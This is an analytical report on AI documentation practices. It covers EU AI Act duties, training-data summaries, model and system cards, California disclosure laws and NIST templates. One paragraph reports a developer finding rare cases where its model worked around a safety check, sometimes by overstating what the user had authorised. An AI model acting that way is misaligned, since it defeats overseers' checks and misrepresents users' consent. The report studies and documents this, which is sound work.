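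The Omnibus lets deployers refer to or copy relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law may already require. The AI Office is to supply a questionnaire. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that public authorities may examine a system more rigorously than Article 27 demands, whereas the Act fully harmonises the provider's duties across the EU. If that is right, a country could have its universities collect more evidence about their students, but could not require additional entries in Proctify's technical documentation.

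Providers and deployers do not have to follow this division of duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet say how well it works.

### AI Cards

Technical documentation can be very long and contain trade secrets, so a provider may not want to show it to customers or the public. Golpayegani and colleagues designed the AI Card as a summary that the provider could share. Use case cards, from some of the same researchers, focus mainly on the intended purpose, while the AI Card also covers technical information and risk management.

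The card has nine sections: general information, intended use, components, data processing, human involvement, risks, quality, planned changes, and regulations and certificates. The intended use section has five parts, which for Proctify are roughly education (the domain), detecting suspicious behaviour during online exams (the purpose), analysing faces (the capability), the institution holding the exam (the deployer) and the student (the subject).

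The section on human involvement is unusually detailed. It distinguishes intended subjects, such as the student sitting the exam, from unintended ones, such as a flatmate who walks past the camera. It also covers whether people know about the system and whether they can opt out of, challenge, correct or reverse its output, which would matter more to a student accused of cheating than the model's architecture.

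The card links to a datasheet, model card or other document for each component, which the component's supplier would presumably write, and does not describe the training data. The visual version also leaves out details of the risks, so someone reading Proctify's card would see roughly how likely and severe the risks were but would not learn about the glasses.

A second, machine-readable version of the card can hold those details. It uses a fixed vocabulary and records how the terms relate, for example that a certain measure reduces a certain risk. A program could then search many cards for systems with no measure against discrimination, compare products before a purchase, or suggest whether a use is high-risk. A provider that replaced a safeguard could update only that entry.

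This makes it easier to automatically compare the data with the setting, which is difficult with Croissant's prose fields. But a term like "education" covers both a university with mostly young students on campus and one that teaches prisoners by correspondence. People would still have to agree on terms for the local details that matter.

In a first test, 23 master's students in law, data protection and AI, some of whom already held senior jobs, looked at the cards and filled in a questionnaire. They gave the framework 66 out of 100 on an adapted usability scale. They thought people would want to use it often (4.2 out of 5), but leaned towards agreeing that users would need technical help (3.4). Four saw no value in it for communicating with the public. Participants suggested adding the system's limitations and more about its tests, which are surprising gaps in a card about risk. Like the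 survey on use case cards, this questionnaire measured only opinions.

### General-purpose models

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to write different documents for different readers. Such a model has no single application context to document.

The most detailed document is for the AI Office and national authorities, which can request it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, it covers the tasks the model should perform, the kinds of system it could be part of, its design, and the computing power and energy it used. The provider also describes the type, origin, amount and main characteristics of the data, and explains how it obtained, selected and cleaned them and how it checked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk,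 must add their evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

Companies that build systems on the model get a shorter document. Under *Annex XII*, it covers the type and origin of the data and how the provider curated them, but not the methods for detecting bias. A deployer further down the chain has no right to either document. If Proctify included a general-purpose model, the university would depend on what Proctify's provider chose to pass on. Providers don't have to write either document for models with a suitable open-source licence and public parameters, unless the models pose systemic risk.

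The Model Documentation Form is meant to simplify this documentation. It is in the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The form combines the items in Annex XII with those in Annex XI that apply to every provider, so providers don't have to write the same facts twice. It also marks who should receive each item, but it doesn't make the information public. A company that does not sign the code has to show in another way that it meets its obligations.

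### The public summary of training content

The only document that providers must make public is a summary of the content used to train the model. This requirement also covers providers of open-source models. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and publish the summary no later than the model itself. For models released before August 2, 2025, the deadline is August 2, 2027. Providers that don't comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

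The Commission designed the template largely for copyright holders and others who want to exercise their rights. It also hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse the data are and guard against discrimination. Data statements serve a similar purpose, but their fields differ a good deal from the template's.

| Data statement | Nearest field in the public summary |
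|---|---|
| Curation rationale | None for the dataset as a whole; if the provider used only part of a large public dataset, its general approach to choosing that part |
| Language varieties | Languages, with a focus on the EU's official ones |
| Language user demographic | Regional or demographic characteristics, if the information is relevant, practicable and "readily available"; also a description of the content collected from websites |
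| Annotator demographic | None; data labelled by people for the provider come under "other sources" |
| Linguistic situation and text characteristics | Types of content, such as fiction, press articles or social media comments |
| Documentation for source datasets | Names and links for large public datasets; a list of the main websites |
| Preprocessing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content |
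| Limitations | None |

The summary gives more detail about websites. Large companies must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from them. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A novelist could use the list to find out whether a certain site supplied training text, but not whether that text included a particular book. Providers must also disclose whether they trained the model on their users' data or on the output of other models.

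Other fields require little detail. A provider gives the amount of text in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a 10,000-fold difference. For data licensed from copyright holders, it only has to give the type of data, such as text or audio. The Commission allowed this lack of detail to protect trade secrets.

The entry on languages would often be the most useful for someone worried about emergent bias, but an entry that lists only "English" gives no more information about accents than a language code does. The summary also covers all the model's training data, often trillions of words, so nobody could describe every speaker. Describing the annotators who shaped a chatbot's answers would be more feasible, because the provider or its contractors hired them.

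### How well providers complete the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading the summaries. By January 12, 2026, more than five months after the duty began, an exhaustive search had found only five. Their Tech Policy Press article, *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reports that four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, and that the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. Providers that publish early and voluntarily share much of their data may be unusually good at writing summaries, so little can be inferred about the industry from these five.

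More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that uses the same method, reported on 39 summaries in August 2026 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The 38 it had graded mostly got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The group concluded that most providers treated the summaries as a formality instead of giving people information they could act on.

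AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a later count, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to lack one. Both numbers have roughly doubled, perhaps partly because the researchers are checking more models. The group again found vague and incomplete entries. It also mentions a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

The template may be partly responsible for the low usefulness grades, since a company could fill in every field honestly and still omit details that readers need to judge bias. Maynard, who has collected the summaries independently, calls the template "deliberately modest" in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* and finds that the exercise reveals more about the regulation than about the models. But the template does not excuse a missing summary. The increase from five to 80 within months suggests that the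 enforcement deadline had some effect, although new models account for part of the increase.

### Letting the provider define the purpose

Most of the duties for high-risk systems depend on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use" (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*). The definition covers what the provider writes in the instructions, technical documentation and advertising.

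There is a good case for this approach, since no company can test a product for every conceivable use, and nobody can judge whether data are representative without knowing whom they should represent. A written purpose also helps customers and authorities hold the provider to its claims. If Proctify's provider advertised reliable monitoring of all students, it could not easily defend itself by citing a narrower description in the manual. The provider must also warn of foreseeable misuse, so it has to consider at least a little more than the intended purpose.

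According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, deployers can take on the provider's duties if they put their own name on a high-risk system, modify it substantially, or turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then help the new one by sharing documentation and known failures and giving it access for testing.

However, the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Suppose a company sells software that tracks attention in video meetings, and its contract includes such a statement. A university that adapted the software to detect cheating in exams would have all the duties of a provider but no right to the documents it needed to fulfil them. This is fair to the company, which never offered an exam tool, and it may deter the university, but it doesn't help the students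 if the university goes ahead anyway.

A provider can also define the conditions of use so that they shift problems onto other people. Proctify requires students to be alone in the room. If the instructions include that condition, the provider could test the system only on people who were alone, and its data would match the intended purpose. A student who shares a bedroom with a brother would still get more alarms. Formally, the student or the university would be at fault, although the students who share rooms are probably the poorer ones.

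The university's impact assessment is the best chance to catch this problem before the exam, because the university has to identify who is likely to be affected "in the specific context". A private company outside Article 27 would not have to do this assessment. Monitoring might reveal the problem only after some students had been accused.

In the Omnibus, EU lawmakers redefined safety components using two tests. A component qualifies if the provider intends it to prevent danger, or if its failure would endanger people's health or safety, whatever the provider intended. Article 10 has no equivalent of the second test, so the data have to suit the setting that the provider describes, even if most customers use the system elsewhere.

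## Public documentation of general-purpose models

Unlike Proctify's provider, the developer of a general-purpose model mostly cannot state what its product is for, because the same model may write code for a bank, translate a letter for a tenant and answer a patient's question about a rash. Other organisations create most of the model's application contexts after its release.

Developers of the leading models publish reports called system cards, which usually cover a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google calls its reports model cards.

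### One page in 210

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is about 210 pages long. The passages on training data and on the people who rate the model's answers take up little more than one page. The table compares the card's introduction, which contains these passages, with a data statement.

| Subject | Anthropic's introduction | What a data statement would add |
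|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data that other models generated | Which texts the curators chose, and why |
| Languages | Claude is multilingual, and its quality varies by language | Each language variety, such as Nigerian English |
| People whose language the data contain | Nothing | Age, gender, native language and social background |
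| Annotators | Workers from data platforms choose between answers and test the model's safety | How many there are, and their backgrounds |
| Processing | Removing duplicates, classifying the data, and following websites' instructions to crawlers | Details of how the data changed at each step |
| Use | A separate policy lists prohibited uses and sets requirements for high-risk ones | The task the curators had in mind |

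The entry on sources in Anthropic's card for Claude is general enough to fit almost any large language model. Anthropic does not name the private datasets or the other models, so a reader cannot tell whose writing Claude learned from. The card includes the company's principles on pay and working conditions for annotators, but no information about who the annotators are.

Anthropic has since upgraded both models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found "no meaningful differences" between the new card's summary of training and those in earlier cards. *Behold Mythos!*, a review of an earlier release, lists the training data as undisclosed.

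OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 70 pages, but its section on data and training starts on page 6 and the next section starts on page 7. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section with the same title. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the company's usual data sources in one sentence: public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Readers concerned about privacy can at least learn from this that the sources include users' data.

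Readers of Google's model cards may need to open several documents. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) published the card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for robots. The card mentions some additional datasets on physical tasks and otherwise refers readers to the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*. That card refers them to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which in turn refers them to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Google presented the last card as more informative than its predecessors about training data, distribution and intended uses.

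Linking to an earlier document avoids repetition, and data statements have done this since 2021, but the new document should also describe what changed. The robotics card refers to "Gemini 3.5 training datasets", while the Gemini 3.5 Flash card describes no datasets and only refers back to Gemini 3 Flash. If Google added data between the two versions, readers cannot find out what it was. The Gemini 3 Flash card also includes directions to the training data for "Gemini 3 Pro Image", a different model, which looks like text left over from another card. Google's researchers had seen teams copy errors this way when they tested Data Cards.

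Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on whether they answer specific questions. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* awards Google a point for naming its crawler control and explaining how websites can opt out. Google scored 0 on the question about the five largest sources of training data from its own products. The text under that question is Google's standard description of a large-scale, diverse dataset, which also appears in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. A company can thus describe its training data without saying which of its products the data came from, which users of those products might want to know first.

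### Tests, safeguards and settings

A system card consists mostly of test results. Anthropic's includes tests of political even-handedness, stereotypes in answers to questions, and performance in several languages. These tests measure the model's behavior directly, whereas a data statement lets readers infer where a model might be biased. Testing is probably more practical for a model trained on more text than anyone could describe, but it finds only the biases its designers thought to look for. A hospital in Abuja that wanted to sort local posts would learn from Anthropic's card that quality varies by language, but would have to run its own test on Nigerian English.

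The cards also show how much a model's behaviour depends on the software around it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with fewer restrictions. Anthropic therefore notes which one it tested in each evaluation.

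The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) includes safety advice. A company that builds a product on the model with different instructions cannot assume the same improvement.

Developers know their own deployment of a model better than any other. Anthropic monitored how its staff used Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around a safety check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. OpenAI's two cards also have sections on internal deployment. Such evidence is more realistic than a laboratory test, but AI developers are unusual users, so we can learn little from it about use in a school or a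 doctors' surgery.

Descriptions of intended use are much broader. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers Astra for customers' "hardest projects" and Sol for "everyday work". A reader can use these phrases to choose between the models, but not to decide whether either suits a particular job. The headings in the GPT-6 Astra card are more specific and list separate tests for health questions and for users under 18.

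### California's disclosure laws

Two California laws set minimum requirements for such documents. AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of the data they used to build them. The law lists 12 items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material. Developers must also state whether they bought or licensed data, when they collected the data, how they processed them, and whether they used synthetic data.

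The list is more useful to copyright holders and people concerned about privacy than to someone looking for bias. It has no item for language varieties, speakers or annotators' backgrounds. One item requires developers to describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, which connects the data with use, but almost any text could further the purpose of a general-purpose model. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over the law in December 2025, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

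SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since the same day and deals mainly with severe risks. Developers releasing a model covered by the law must publish a transparency report that gives the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

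This probably explains some of the plainer sentences in Anthropic's card, such as "Claude outputs text only" and the pointer to a support page. Anthropic describes how it complies in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which also covers the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that such thresholds exclude many models that other developers download and build on.

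### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model has public weights, although its training data and code usually are not public. Anyone can download the model, train it further and release the result. The original developer cannot monitor how people use these copies or withdraw them all, so documentation is one of its few ways to influence later use.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026.

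| Document or entry | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| Licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

The figure for safety is generous because Chae and colleagues searched for keywords, so a single relevant term could count. Gao and colleagues' similar search for ethical terms produced many irrelevant hits. Even by Chae and colleagues' measure, only 183 of the 500 cards mentioned harmful bias or homogenisation. The cards that discussed safety often contained warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests or conditions behind them, which would be of little use to a company planning a customer service chatbot.

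How much a card contained depended mostly on who wrote it. Cards for Meta's and Google's models tended to include more of the keywords, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models fewer. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Chae and colleagues conclude that demand from users has not improved documentation, and that someone will have to set minimum requirements.

They also identify a problem with how models' origins are documented. Developers often train a new model on the output of an older one, or use the older model to judge the new one's answers. The new model can then inherit the older one's behaviour, including which requests it refuses. Few model cards describe this history in a standard way, so a developer who downloads the model cannot tell where its behaviour came from. The 2021 guide to data statements addresses part of this problem with its rule on machine-generated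 text.

Acceptable use policies come closer to documenting the application context because they set out what people may not do with a model. But they may not be binding. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the models came with permissive open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let people use them for almost anything. A separate policy that forbids some of those uses conflicts with the licence. American courts are also sceptical of terms that a website only links to, unless users had adequate notice of them. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Qwen's model cards and licences do not mention the policy.

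Chae and colleagues propose three connected documents. A "safety card" would cover the model's ancestry, the training that shaped its values and refusals, and the results of safety tests. A standard use policy would set limits on use, and a licence written for open-weight models would make those limits binding. This would clarify what the developer permits, which a model card alone cannot do. It would not help the developer find violations, as Chae and colleagues acknowledge. Some developers would probably also refuse such a licence, because restrictions on use conflict with the usual definition of open source, which rules out discrimination between fields of use.

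### NIST's templates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to make public documentation more uniform. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) set out its proposal in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft released in July. NIST says it will consider comments received by September 16 in the next version, which may be final. It will then submit the text to the American committee that works on international AI standards. Companies would be free to ignore the resulting standard. The draft uses "shall" for things a company must do only if it wants to claim conformity.

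The draft has one template for datasets and another for models. Each comes in a basic version and a "default profile", which has more detailed fields and stricter requirements.

| Field | Dataset, basic | Dataset, default | Model, basic | Model, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Sometimes recommended | Optional | Recommended |
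| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Sometimes required | Optional | Sometimes required |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Required | – | – |
| Design | – | – | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | – | – | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Sometimes required | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Sometimes recommended | Optional | Recommended |
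| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

A document that only identifies a model could conform to the basic template. Amironesei and Dunietz made this version flexible because it has to work for every kind of organisation and model. The default profiles are more demanding, and a company that claims conformity has to specify which version it followed.

The default model profile has fields for the intended task, the sectors the model is for, the people it may benefit or affect, the organisations that deploy it, expected uses and uses to avoid. It also has a field for reports after deployment, including major uses and feedback. The developer of a speech recogniser could list the doctors' surgeries that use it and what their patients complained about. But most of these fields are optional and the developer fills them in, so the surgeries' experience would appear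 only if they reported it to the developer and the developer included it.

Limitations matter more, and the developer should describe them if it knows people are likely to try the model for something it does badly. For example, a supplier that had heard complaints about how its model handles Yorkshire accents would have a clear reason to mention the problem.

The dataset profile covers the people behind the data in less detail than a data statement does. It recommends describing the role of annotators and how the developer measured their agreement, but it doesn't include their backgrounds. It has no field for language varieties or speakers' demographics. For a dataset with a defined task, the developer must describe how it checked that the data suit that task, including whether their distribution is adequate. The developer could discuss accents there, but nothing in the field prompts it to.

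The model profile recommends results on established benchmarks but makes reporting performance by group optional, even though disaggregated evaluation was the main reason for model cards. Developers must include a risk analysis for a dataset if people have publicly traced harm to it or to similar datasets, but the model profile only recommends one for a model in the same position.

Other fields would help fill in the history that Chae and colleagues found missing. Developers should describe how they generated any synthetic data, and an optional field lets them list the models from which theirs derives.

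Anyone may write a further profile for a particular sector, country or level of risk. A profile can add fields and make existing ones compulsory, but it cannot relax the basic template. Hospitals could agree on a profile for clinical prediction tools that requires the definition of the illness and the results of outside tests. An association of language researchers could add the elements of a data statement. Both could build on the draft's common structure, but suppliers would still need a reason to adopt their profiles.

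### What more detail costs

Amironesei and Dunietz name four trade-offs. The first is between informativeness and judiciousness, since information that helps one reader may harm someone else, for example when details of a training dataset reveal personal facts about the people in it. Longer documents are also harder to understand, and they are more expensive to maintain and go out of date more easily. Finally, updating documentation throughout development improves it but takes staff time.

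They suggest partial remedies, such as separate versions for different readers or a layout that shows details only on request. Beyond that, they say each organisation should decide according to its own context and objectives. This is realistic for a voluntary standard, but a developer's objectives may include concealing a weakness. Chae and colleagues found large differences between developers, as would be expected with such freedom.

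Amironesei and Dunietz also argue in the draft that the prospect of publishing documentation could improve a model even if nobody reads it, because staff often behave differently when they expect their decisions to become visible. They cite no study for this. Boyd's small experiment with datasheets tested the effect on people who received the document, not on those who had to write it.

Industry has been fairly supportive of standard documentation practices. Many groups, especially companies, told NIST that such practices would reduce the time, effort and expertise needed to write and use documentation. They mainly want to build on one another's work more quickly. That helps explain why the US government is drafting templates for developers of other tools even as it drops compulsory source attributes for clinical ones.

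### Leaving out the system

The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, including the weights. By this definition, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, and the template does not cover the safeguards that distinguish them. It also would not cover the instruction not to use a speakerphone or the list of callers who bypass Emma.

Amironesei and Dunietz excluded whole systems because they think practices for documenting them are less mature and there is too little literature to base a standard on. They also found no principled way to include some components, such as the filters that check a model's output, without including everything else. They have asked reviewers for suggestions and leave systems to future work.

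The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil society group, had objected to the exclusion in an earlier outline from September 2025. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that CDT argued that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact. CDT had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and wanted NIST to acknowledge that system documentation is important and make clear that future work would focus on it.

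IBM's FactSheets, use case cards, AI Cards and the four linked cards from the bicycle example all describe more than a model, so a standard for documenting the application context could build on them. There is little evidence that these formats improve decisions, but there is also little evidence that datasheets and model cards do. The main difference is that many more people use datasheets and model cards. Wide use is a reasonable basis for a standard, because standards are meant to make common practice consistent, but it also means that the documents most relevant to deployers will be standardized last.

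The July draft does cover several of CDT's other requests:

| CDT's request about the 2025 outline | The July 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Distinguish data for initial training, later fine-tuning and evaluation | Separate entries for each use of a dataset |
| Cover both meanings of robustness: resistance to attack and consistent performance in changed conditions | One field that covers both |
| Give governance a larger role | A recommended field in both templates |
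| Document how the parts of a system interact | Left to future work |

### Existing cards against the templates

*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) compares Hugging Face's cards with the 2025 outline. In December 2025 the site had about 2.3 million models, and 753,881 of them, almost a third, had no card. Around 1.5 million had no tag naming the model's task. The near-complete coverage among the 500 most downloaded models is therefore far from typical of the site.

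To compare structure, Bajcsy and Keyrouz looked for headings that resembled those in the templates. They measured the overlap as

$$\text{overlap} = 100 \times \frac{\text{length of the words in common}}{\text{length of the card's heading}}$$

and counted a heading as a match if the result was above 25. The table shows the share of cards with at least one match.

| Group of cards | Number | Dataset template | Model template |
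|---|---|---|---|
| Most downloaded or most liked models | 39 | 56% | 54% |
| Models with 1 to 100,000 downloads | 92 | 35% | 35% |
| Even sample from the whole ranking | 16 | 31% | 44% |

This test is very lenient, since the heading "Evaluation results" would match the template's "Evaluation" whatever the section contained. Even so, about two-thirds of the cards in the middle group had no match. However, the card writers were not trying to follow these templates, and some may have covered the same subjects under other headings or without headings.

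Bajcsy and Keyrouz also compared vocabulary. The top two words on their list for Hugging Face are "information" and "needed", probably because Hugging Face's template marks empty fields with "More Information Needed" and many developers never replace the phrase.

Other results from this comparison are doubtful. The paper lists "available" and "number" among the words that never occur in any of the nearly 1.6 million cards, which suggests an error in processing the text. The paper's estimate of whether better-documented models are more popular relies on the same word counts. The correlation between the documentation and popularity rankings was weak in the more varied groups (0.31 and 0.33) and absent among the most popular models (−0.04).

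The absence of a link among popular models agrees with Chae and colleagues' findings for their top 500. Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest that all these models have adequate documentation, so small differences no longer matter. But Chae and colleagues looked at the contents more closely and found many of the cards inadequate. On their evidence, a model can become one of the most popular even if the people who build on it can't learn from its card where it came from or how it fails.

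## How the documents compare, and whether data statements can cover the application context

The table compares the main documents by what they describe, who writes them and when, and how much they record about the origin of the data, bias and the application.

| Document | What it describes | Who writes it, and when | Origin of data | Bias | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement | A language dataset | Curators, ideally from before collection | Detailed, including speakers and annotators | Whose language is present or missing | The curators' purpose; permitted uses |
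| Datasheet | Any dataset | Dataset makers, during and after collection | Detailed, but little on annotators | Known subgroups and errors | Past, possible and unsuitable tasks |
| Croissant file with responsible-AI fields | Any dataset | Dataset makers, before publication | Sources and processing steps | Groups over- or under-represented | Uses with evidence; settings to avoid |
| Model card | A trained model | Developer, at release | Brief | Performance by group | Intended and out-of-scope uses |
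| RiskCards assessment | Risks of one application | Assessors, for a particular product | None | Who could suffer, and how | A short description |
| Use case card | One intended use | Provider, during design | None | People affected; possible misuse | Detailed, as the provider plans it |
| Four linked cards | Use, data, model and operation | Developer, throughout development | Detailed | Fit between data and conditions of use | Detailed |
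| US source attributes | A clinical prediction tool | Software company; hospitals can add to them | Which patients the data include | Fairness measures and results | Intended and cautioned uses; local results, if any |
| EU technical documentation | A high-risk system | Provider, before sale | Detailed | Accuracy for specific groups | The setting the provider intends |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | One use of a high-risk system | Deployer, before first use | None | Groups at risk | Detailed, for the actual place |
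| EU public summary | A general-purpose model's training content | Provider, by release | Broad categories and main websites | Almost nothing | None |
| System card | A released model or product | Developer, at release | Very brief | Test results | Broad; sometimes the developer's own use |
| NIST's draft templates | A dataset or a model | Developer, during development | Detailed for datasets | Results by group are optional | Optional or recommended; leaves out the surrounding system |

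The people who know most about the data usually finish documenting it before anyone has decided where the system will be used. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment is the only document in the table that deployers alone must write, and it has no entry for training data. The US source attributes came closest to being a document that suppliers and deployers write together, because a hospital could add its own test results to the supplier's description, but the requirement ends on December 28, 2026.

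The documents also record different facts about bias. A data statement records a possible cause, such as a missing group of speakers. A model card records an effect, such as a higher error rate for that group, and an impact assessment records who would suffer from it. In the DiseaseAlert scenario, the possible cause was the edited English in the training data, the effect was the errors on posts from Abuja, and the people who suffered were the patients who took unnecessary tests. Someone who saw only one of these facts could easily have thought it unimportant.

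Few of the documents make anyone responsible for comparing the data with the setting where the system is used. The main exceptions are the four linked cards and the EU's technical documentation, which covers only the setting the provider intends.

### A counterpart for each element

A data statement describes people, their language and the circumstances in which they used it. A deployer would have to describe much the same things about the place where the system is used, so each of the nine original elements has a fairly natural counterpart. The last column of the table gives invented entries for the hospital in Abuja.

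| Data statement | Application counterpart | DiseaseAlert in Abuja |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Why the organisation uses the system, and for which decisions | To spot outbreaks early and decide which tests to order |
| Language variety | Varieties the system will meet | Mostly Nigerian English, often mixed with other languages |
| Speaker demographic | Users, and other people the system affects | Physicians; people who post; patients, many of whom never post |
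| Annotator demographic | People who judge the output there | Two infection specialists, who check each alert |
| Speech situation | Situation of use | Staff read alerts at the start of a shift, with little time to question them |
| Text characteristics | Input the system will receive | Short, informal posts with local words for symptoms |
| Recording quality | Technical conditions | Many posts lack a precise location |
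| Provenance appendix | Other components, and what each does with the output of the last | A language identifier; the software discards every post it rejects |
| Other | Anything else, such as local rules | The hospital must report certain diseases |

This pairing is an untested synthesis, not a published standard. Some rows also don't match one to one. The speakers in a dataset correspond to several groups at the hospital, because one person writes a post, another reads the alert, and a third takes the test. Rauh and colleagues make a similar distinction for harmful text, which can hurt the people it describes, its readers, the person it appears to come from, or society at large. They also warn that some data may be missing because they are hard to collect, for instance where few people have internet access. The hospital should therefore list people who post nothing, because DiseaseAlert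 cannot detect an outbreak among them, however well its language identifier works.

The row on annotators covers the standard for a correct answer. The specialists who check the alerts may apply a different standard from the people who labelled the training data. If they do, the hospital may find many errors in a system that did well in the developer's tests.

Provenance has the least obvious counterpart in the application context. In a data statement, it covers the earlier datasets that a dataset was built from, and at the hospital it would cover the other software the system connects to. Engineers have worked out this part in some detail for factories. Schieseck, Topalis and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Formal Model for Artificial Intelligence Applications in Automation Systems* that datasheets, model cards and FactSheets describe the AI components and the data, but not the technical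 system around them. They propose a machine-readable model that uses an existing industrial standard for each part, such as one for production processes and one for AI terms, and adds a layer that links the parts. An operator could then look up where a factory records its production data, or which communication path a model uses.

The links matter because a change in one part can disrupt another. Schieseck and colleagues point out that replacing a sensor can make an AI application worse even when the new sensor produces better data, because the model was trained on data from the old one. A doctors' surgery that bought new telephones could have the same problem with its speech recogniser.

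### The Context Brief

The closest published proposal is the Context Brief, which Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) describe in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*. An organisation writes this document before choosing tests for a system. The brief lists the people involved, the likely uses, the local constraints, the decisions at stake and what is still unknown.

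Their example is a publicly owned rail company with 1,000 employees. It wants software that ranks applicants for the job of rail operations controller, along with a chatbot that its staff can ask about the candidates. The team collects people's concerns and turns each one into something an evaluator can define and observe:

| Concern | What to evaluate |
|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time or create rework? | Productivity |
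| Do employees rely on it too much and lose skills? | Over-reliance |
| Does it shift liability to frontline workers? | Accountability |
| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity |

The team also describes how the software could lead to each outcome. A ranking may influence recruiters through its scores and, especially when they are short of time, through the order in which they see the applications. An accuracy figure would not measure the effect of the order. The brief therefore separates questions that evaluators can answer using only the model's output from those that require watching people at work.

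This is a more thorough way to study a workplace than filling in nine fields. However, the brief's main contents do not include where the training data came from, so a reader could not tell from the brief alone that a recruitment model had learned mostly from the records of office workers. Holmes and colleagues illustrate the process with a hypothetical company and do not report whether it leads to better decisions. A deployer could use their method to fill in the application column and then compare it with the data statement.

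### When the mix of people changes

For some rows, the comparison can produce a number. Suppose the language identifier in DiseaseAlert meets two groups of English posts. It correctly recognises 95% of the posts that resemble edited American or British English, but only 55% of those in other varieties. If *s* is a group's share of the posts and *a* is the accuracy for that group, then

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \sum_g s_g \times a_g.$$

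The table applies this to 10,000 English posts in each place.

| | American Midwest | Abuja |
|---|---|---|
| Posts like edited English | 95% | 20% |
| Posts in other varieties | 5% | 80% |
| Calculation | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.55 | 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.55 |
| Expected accuracy | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| English posts discarded | 700 | 3,700 |

The identifier and its accuracy for each group are the same in both places, so the fall from 0.93 to 0.63 comes entirely from the different mix of groups. In Abuja, 3,600 of the 3,700 discarded posts are in the varieties that the identifier handles badly.

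The hospital can also calculate what share of its posts must be like edited English for DiseaseAlert to be accurate enough. With these two accuracies, the expected accuracy is 0.55 plus 0.40 times that share. If the hospital needed an accuracy of 0.85, at least 75% of its posts would have to be like edited English. Staff could estimate the actual share in an afternoon by reading a random sample of 200 posts. If 40 of them resembled edited English, the share would be 20%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. The expected accuracy would then be between 0.61 and 0.65, which is too low for the hospital to use the system.

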